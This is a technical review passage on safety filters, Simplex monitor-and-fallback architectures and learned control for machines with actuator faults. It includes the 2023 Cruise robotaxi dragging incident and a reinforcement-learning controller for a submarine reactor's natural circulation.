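A worst-case filter guards against the whole range of possible dynamics, so it doesn't have to choose one model. In the test with this filter, the quadrotor never hit an obstacle, but only because it climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never returned.

In the scalar system, such caution can leave the filter with no acceptable action. If it has to allow for any b from 0.1 to 1, it can accept no action above x = 1.909, even on a healthy machine that could easily recover. If the range is −1 to 1, which includes reversed controls, the limit falls to x = 1.818, because any action that helps under one sign of b does harm under the other.

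Robust adaptive filters are designed to become less cautious as data arrive. They start with a wide range of possible values and discard those that contradict the measurements. Suppose healthy flight has narrowed b to between 0.95 and 1.05. If a fault then reduces b to 0.1, the true value lies outside the range. AL-Sunni and colleagues point out that the standard version cannot widen the range again, because it assumes that the unknown values are constant. More data only narrow the range around the pre-fault value. Some newer designs allow the values to vary, but they need limits on the variation or its form.

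Other work adds a safety margin for the period when the estimate is still wrong. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) applies the limit to the reference model that an adaptive controller follows, and leaves room for the gap between that model and the real machine. For example, if the machine may stray 0.3 from its reference, a limit of 2 on the machine becomes 1.7 on the reference. Daş and van Wijk (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, combine a recoverability test with online estimates of actuator effectiveness. Their proof of safety under limited actuation relies on certified bounds on the estimation error, and an abrupt fault would invalidate bounds from the healthy period.

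A filter's guarantee also depends on the size of the error. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a suitably designed filter can maintain its original limit under small actuation errors, but only a wider limit under larger ones. A weak actuator is a difficult case because the shortfall in control grows with the command, so the error is largest when the machine must brake hardest.

### When no action passes the test

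A damaged machine may reach a state in which the safety filter cannot certify any action, but the program still has to send a command to the actuators.

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to combine a barrier filter with model-free reinforcement learning and an online model. The filter can relax the limit by an amount ε, at a very high penalty, so it always finds the action that breaks the limit least. Cheng and colleagues prove that the machine then stays within a somewhat larger limit, provided that ε does not keep growing. On the scalar machine with b = 0.1, ε does keep growing. The smallest possible violation is 0.1 from x = 2 and 0.21 from x = 2.1, and the machine could not stop at any larger limit.

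Their online model also has a gap that matters for actuator faults. It learns an error d(x) that depends on the state but not on the action. If b falls to 0.1 under the policy u = −0.6x, the unexplained motion is 0.54x, and the program adds this to the healthy model:

x(t+1) = 1.64x(t) + u(t).

This model follows the other explanation from the first section, in which the machine is less stable and the actuator is healthy. It predicts the effect of the old policy perfectly but overestimates what stronger braking would achieve. Under this model, the machine can recover from any deviation up to 1.56, but the true limit is 1.

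Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, study what to do when the model is too uncertain to certify anything. While at least one action is certain enough, their program requires even the pessimistic estimate of each action to be safe. Once no action meets that standard, it switches to optimism and chooses the action with the highest value of

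predicted change in h + uncertainty.

The action either moves the machine away from the limit or disproves the optimistic estimate, which narrows the choice for the next step. If the program can sample quickly enough, it provably finds a certified action, with high probability, before the machine reaches its limit.

The proof assumes that every state has a safe action, with some margin to spare. It therefore applies when the machine's dynamics are unknown, but not when the fault has removed the control needed to stay safe, and the program cannot distinguish these cases just after a fault. The machine must also be able to recover from a wrong first action. Suppose b might be 1 or −1 and the program first tries u = −1. If b is actually −1, the machine moves from x = 0.5 to 1.55, from which it can recover, but from x = 1 it moves to 2.1, beyond the limit of 2.

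Capone and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on a car following another vehicle and on a quadrotor. It found certified actions after about six seconds for the car and two for the quadrotor. However, it could take up to 100,000 measurements per second, and the quadrotor could produce a thrust acceleration of about 1,500 times gravity. Real machines, especially damaged ones, have far less power to correct a bad guess. At lower sampling rates the method sometimes failed, though less often than random test actions did.

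### How an override removes the learning signal

A filter that protects a learning policy can also prevent it from learning. The usual policy update multiplies three effects: how a change in the network alters the proposed action, how the proposed action alters the executed one, and how the executed action alters the critic's estimate. When a filter replaces the proposal with a fixed safe action, the second effect is zero, so the update is zero.

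The critic also loses information. At x = 1.9 on the healthy scalar machine, the filter changes proposals of 0, +0.5 and +1 to the same −0.09. All three lead to the same state and reward, so the data don't show that +1 was the worst proposal. A policy can therefore keep proposing actions that the filter has to correct. After a fault, that policy depends on the filter's model being right at almost every step.

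Cao and colleagues showed that a safe controller and a learning policy can work against each other. In their cart-pole simulation, the safe controller always steered towards the centre of the track, but the policy had to hold the cart 0.1 or 0.2 metres from it. With a hard override, the policy at first needed fewer interventions, but it stopped improving after about 20,000 steps and the critic's errors rose sharply.

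Their own method, AutoSafe, blends the two actions gradually:

u = (1 − λ)u_policy + λu_safe.

The weight λ on the safe controller's action is 0 well inside the safe region and reaches 1 at the boundary, so the policy keeps some influence, and some learning signal, until it reaches the boundary. The policy's action and its random variation are both multiplied by 1 − λ. A learned parameter p determines how late the safe controller takes over, with larger values delaying it. Halfway to the boundary, λ is 0.27 for p = 2 but only 0.05 for p = 6.

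The table shows the average number of violations over five training runs.

| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose control | Quadrotor | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Barrier filter | 44 | 13 | 877 | 17,502 |
| Hard switch to a safe controller | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AutoSafe also learned the harder tasks better, with an average return of 741 on the quadrotor compared with 18 for the hard switch. In a real cart-pole experiment, it learned safely in three runs and gradually relied less on the safe controller. The barrier filter's results show that a method designed to enforce hard limits may still break them often.

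None of these experiments included a fault, and AutoSafe takes its safe controller and safe region from a model of the machine. If the safe action were u = −0.6x and b fell to 0.1, blending towards it would not stabilise the machine. Shrinking the variation near the boundary also conflicts with the need for excitation, because it would yield the least data about a damaged machine's actuators when that data was most needed.

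Cinun and Hu preserve the learning signal differently. Their formula changes a command only in the direction that affects safety, so a robot that may not walk faster towards a wall can still learn how to move along it. The policy's update accounts for how the filter changes commands. When they instead trained the policy as if the filter passed every change straight through, success in the hardest layout fell from 61% to 6%, although the filter itself worked as before.

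The policy can also learn to respect the limit during training, so that it can run without a filter afterwards. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, filtered a humanoid robot's actions during simulated training and rewarded the policy for proposing safe ones. The real robot then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles with no filter running. This saves computing time, but the policy's learned behaviour suits the dynamics it trained on. After a fault, engineers would have no separate model to correct.

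### How a filter can create oscillations

A safety filter can keep a machine within its limits but prevent it from settling where it should. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding a filter to a stable controller can create unwanted resting points, endless oscillations or motion that grows without bound.

In one example, a system with three state variables would return to its target by itself, but a spherical obstacle of radius 1 lies in the way. The filter cancels only the part of the motion that points into the obstacle. On one circle behind the obstacle, the remaining motion is pure rotation, so the state goes round forever without entering the obstacle or reaching the target. Changing the barrier function for the same obstacle doesn't remove this orbit.

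For systems with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues show that a filter that intervenes late enough rules out such oscillations. But intervening late leaves less room for model error, so it suits a healthy machine better than a damaged one. They also show that for any linear system with fewer inputs than state variables, some choice of limits makes the state grow without bound from certain starting points, whatever the controller does. Many machines have fewer inputs than state variables even when healthy, and a dead actuator removes another input.

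A wrong diagnosis can cause a simpler oscillation. Suppose a false alarm makes the filter assume b = 0.1 on a healthy scalar machine while the task keeps pushing x towards its limit of 2. At x = 1.9 the filter applies −0.9, which drops x to 1.19. The policy then drives x back to the limit, and the cycle repeats.

Even a filter with a correct model can weaken the controller it protects. In *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) point out that while the filter is acting, the limit determines the action instead of the controller's feedback. The controller may then tolerate less extra gain or delay than its designers intended. They propose filtering the pilot's or guidance system's command rather than the controller's output. In a simulated missile, this kept the angle of attack within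 its limits. However, the filter needs a model of how the aircraft and its controller respond together, and a fault changes that response too.

Engineers can also tune the controller and the filter together. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated linear systems that had to avoid obstacles, and removed false resting points where the systems had got stuck under the original design. The tuning uses many simulated trajectories of a known system, so engineers would have to repeat it with a new model after a fault.

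## Stopping or continuing after a fault

Unlike a safety filter, which corrects individual actions and leaves the learned policy in control, the Simplex architecture switches control to a trusted fallback controller while recovery is still possible. Engineers originally used it to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers without a shutdown. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to systems that rely on deep learning, and other engineers have used it with reinforcement learning.

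### A trusted controller in reserve

A Simplex system has an untrusted controller, a fallback controller and a monitor. The untrusted controller performs better and normally runs the machine, but nobody has proved it safe. The fallback is usually simpler and more cautious, and engineers have verified that it keeps the machine within its limits. At every step, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still recover if the machine carried out the untrusted controller's next command. If not, the fallback takes over.

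*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the set of states from which a fallback can recover. Every state in the set must satisfy the safety limits, and the fallback must keep the machine in the set. This set may be much smaller than the recoverable set, because the fallback may not use the best available actions. In the scalar system with b = 0.1, for example, the recoverable set extends to a deviation of 1, but the fallback u = −0.6x can't correct even a small deviation.

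*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a rover whose fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. A rover moving at speed v with maximum deceleration a stops within a distance of v²/(2a). At 2 m/s with a deceleration of 2 m/s², that is 1 metre, so the monitor must switch to the fallback while the nearest obstacle is still more than 1 metre away. If a fault halves the braking power, the rover needs 2 metres. A monitor that still uses the old figure switches at about 1 metre, and the rover hits the obstacle at 1.4 m/s.

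Small errors in the model can also delay the switch on a healthy machine. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex system for a wheeled robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path, as a delivery robot on a pavement might. The fallback controller, which has a slower and a faster version, steers towards a point further along the path. A program took about 100 minutes to calculate the states from which each version could recover. The researchers tested the system by repeatedly making the main controller steer the wrong way.

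The first tests were 4,000 simulations using the same equations as the program. In these, predicting one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. On the real robot, the monitor had to predict much further ahead.

| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Largest deviation of the real robot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.3 m |
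| 0.5 seconds | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.7 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay, which probably explains the difference. The system also supervised a neural network trained on human driving demonstrations, using a 0.6-second prediction. In three runs on an outdoor track, the fallback intervened about once per run, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path.

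### What must remain true of the fallback

These tests imitated a faulty controller, so the fallback was still steering an undamaged robot. A physical fault affects both the main controller and the fallback. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) warn in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design may fail after physical damage, because the damage changes the dynamics that engineers designed the fallback for. Their version has a robust fault-tolerant fallback, but it covers only a certain class of physical failures.

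After a fault, the fallback must still be able to run. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains, the guarantee holds only if the fallback and the monitor both work correctly in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system they share can remove the protection. The fallback also needs working sensors and enough control effectiveness, and it must take over while it can still recover the damaged machine.

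Returning control to the main controller is a separate decision. Jäger and colleagues do so once the robot is back near its path. This suits a brief error, but after lasting damage the main controller might soon drive the robot off its path again.

Finally, the fallback has to end in a safe state. Engineers can easily overlook this when the fallback is to pull over and stop.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

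Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct what followed and later published a redacted version of its technical analysis (Cruise, 2024). Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) advises readers to assume that the published account shows the company in the best possible light.

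| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.25 s | The car begins to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to move again |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

After the first stop, the car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She was severely injured.

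### A detected collision with the wrong diagnosis

The car detected the collision almost at once. Its software then chose between pulling over and staying where it was, based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software located the impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. The pedestrian was lying in front of the car, but the laser sensors used for this could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

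The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software concluded that the car still had to move.

The critical error behind this choice was about the pedestrian's position. Exponent found that the car's failure to classify her consistently as a person did not affect the choice, because the collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person.

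The car selected one of its prepared responses rather than updating a policy, and staying still would have been safer. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. No component had changed, so this was not a fault in the sense used in fault-tolerant control. But the incident shows how a system can correctly detect an event, misdiagnose it and then do harm by responding to the diagnosis.

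The car did not need to diagnose the problem to make its second stop. The trapped pedestrian made the left rear wheel turn differently from the others, and the car stopped in response to this mismatch without recognising that anyone was underneath. Had it not stopped, it could have continued pulling over for up to 100 feet. Exponent calls the stop immediate, but the car took another three seconds to come to rest. Koopman notes that this response was designed to slow the car gradually.

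### What the car needed to know before moving

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists 950 vehicles in the recall that followed. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It updated the collision-detection software and said the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Cruise did not explain how the update worked, so it is unclear whether the cars would now remain stationary after any ambiguous collision or only after one like this.

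Stopping in traffic is also risky, which is why Cruise designed the car to pull over. The industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the option with the least risk. Stranded Cruise cars had also blocked streets and drawn heavy criticism, which Koopman suggests may have influenced the design.

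Comparing the expected harms of moving and waiting favours waiting. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car or close beside it. Moving makes sense only if p times the harm of dragging a person is less than the harm of blocking the lane. If dragging someone is 1,000 times worse than blocking the lane until somebody has checked, the car should move only if p is below 0.1%. After the car has hit what may be a person and lost track of her, p could hardly be that low.

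Koopman's rule is that before the car moves, it must know where all nearby pedestrians and other vulnerable road users are, including anyone underneath it. Otherwise, it should wait for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but its car was already pulling over by then. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

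A remote operator can also make mistakes. One of Cruise's remote assistants saw the pedestrian thrown onto the hood, yet the company initially classed the accident as minor, based on the remote team's report, and took two hours to reclassify it as major. An operator who can authorise the car to move therefore needs a clear view around and under it, and a standing instruction to leave it where it is when in doubt.

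### When a submarine reactor loses a coolant pump

Staying still is a sensible default for a car that may have someone underneath it, but a submarine whose reactor loses a coolant pump has no such clear default. In a pressurised water reactor, pumps move water past the hot core, and the water carries heat to the steam generators. Losing a pump can force a scram, in which the control rods drop and shut the reactor down.

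Montana, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, point out that shutting down a submarine's reactor can be safe for the reactor but create a safety problem for the vessel, and another system then has to manage that problem. The submarine loses its main source of power, possibly while submerged, and the core still needs cooling because radioactive decay continues to produce heat.

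The alternative is natural circulation, in which heated water becomes less dense and rises while cooled water sinks, which keeps the water moving without a pump. This allows degraded operation at limited power. But the flow depends on the submarine's tilt, so an amount of heat that is safe when the submarine is level may overheat part of the loop when it tilts.

### Training a policy for natural circulation

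Montana and colleagues trained a policy for this mode on a simulated cooling loop with two legs. Each leg had a heat exchanger to remove heat and four heaters to represent the reactor. At every step, the policy received the tilt and each leg's current and two previous temperatures. It then chose which of the eight heaters to switch on, which gives 256 combinations. The reward was

r = n below the temperature limit, and r = n − c at or above it,

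where n is the number of heaters switched on and c is a fixed penalty.

The size of the penalty c matters because nothing else enforces the temperature limit. Running all eight heaters and exceeding the limit gives a reward of 8 − c per step, while running five and staying below it gives 5, so overheating would give more reward if c were less than 3.

The researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation, entirely in the simulator. Each training run started from a random temperature and tilt. The policy stayed fixed after training, so it could not learn during a fault.

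In the simulated tests, the policy kept the temperature below the limit from various starting temperatures and tilts. In one run, the researchers tilted the loop by 35 degrees and later reduced a heat exchanger's cooling capacity. The policy switched off some heaters after the tilt and more after the fault. The training described in the study varied only the temperature and tilt, so the heat-exchanger fault was probably new to the policy. It could respond without diagnosing the fault because the temperatures showed that the loop needed less heat.

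This makes accurate temperature readings essential. Montana and colleagues trained a version of the policy with errors of up to 1 K in its inputs, chosen to make the best action as uncertain as possible. After an initial transient, this version kept the temperature below the limit even with errors of 4 K, but larger errors caused overheating. It also ran closer to the limit than a version trained with random errors, which provides more power but leaves less margin for another fault.

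### Checking the policy and the simulator

To understand the policy, the researchers fitted a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, to its choices. The tree used only the current temperatures of the two legs and matched the policy's action up to 97% of the time. One of its rules reduces heating in leg 1 above 337.45 K, just below the limit of 338 K. The tree is useful for inspecting the policy, but Montana and colleagues say the tree could not control the loop.

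The tree also showed that the policy would switch on all the heaters if one leg were much hotter than the other. Montana and colleagues argue that this may not matter, because the physics of the loop prevents such large differences. That reasoning is risky after a fault, because a blocked leg, for example, might make those differences possible. Montana and colleagues suggest that engineers could correct such behaviour manually or by changing the training.

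The simulator is far simpler than a submarine reactor. Its temperature limit is 338 K (65 °C), whereas the water in a working pressurised water reactor is typically around 300 °C. Its heaters can switch off completely, but a reactor core keeps producing decay heat after shutdown. The tests also began with natural circulation under way, so they did not cover the loss of the pump or the transition that follows.

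Montana and colleagues did not compare the policy with a conventional controller, such as a thermostat that switches off heaters near the limit, so their results show that reinforcement learning can control this simulated loop, but not that it is the best method. They also did not test the policy with a separate monitor and fallback.

### Who should choose between shutdown and continued operation

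The learned policy should not decide whether to keep the reactor running, because its reward depends only on heat output and a temperature limit. The policy has no information about the submarine's depth, the state of its backup power or how urgently the crew needs propulsion. Montana and colleagues do not discuss who should make the decision, but the crew can better weigh these risks.

Before continuing to run the reactor, the crew would need reliable temperature and tilt readings, evidence that natural circulation can remove enough heat, and enough time to shut down if conditions worsen. Before shutting it down, they would need to know that the vessel can manage without the reactor's power and that the core will still get enough cooling.

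A separate protection system could shut down the reactor if the temperature came too close to the limit. This would be a Simplex system, with the learned policy as the untrusted controller and shutdown as the fallback. If the temperature could rise faster than the crew could respond, engineers would have to make part of the decision in advance by choosing the temperature that triggers shutdown.
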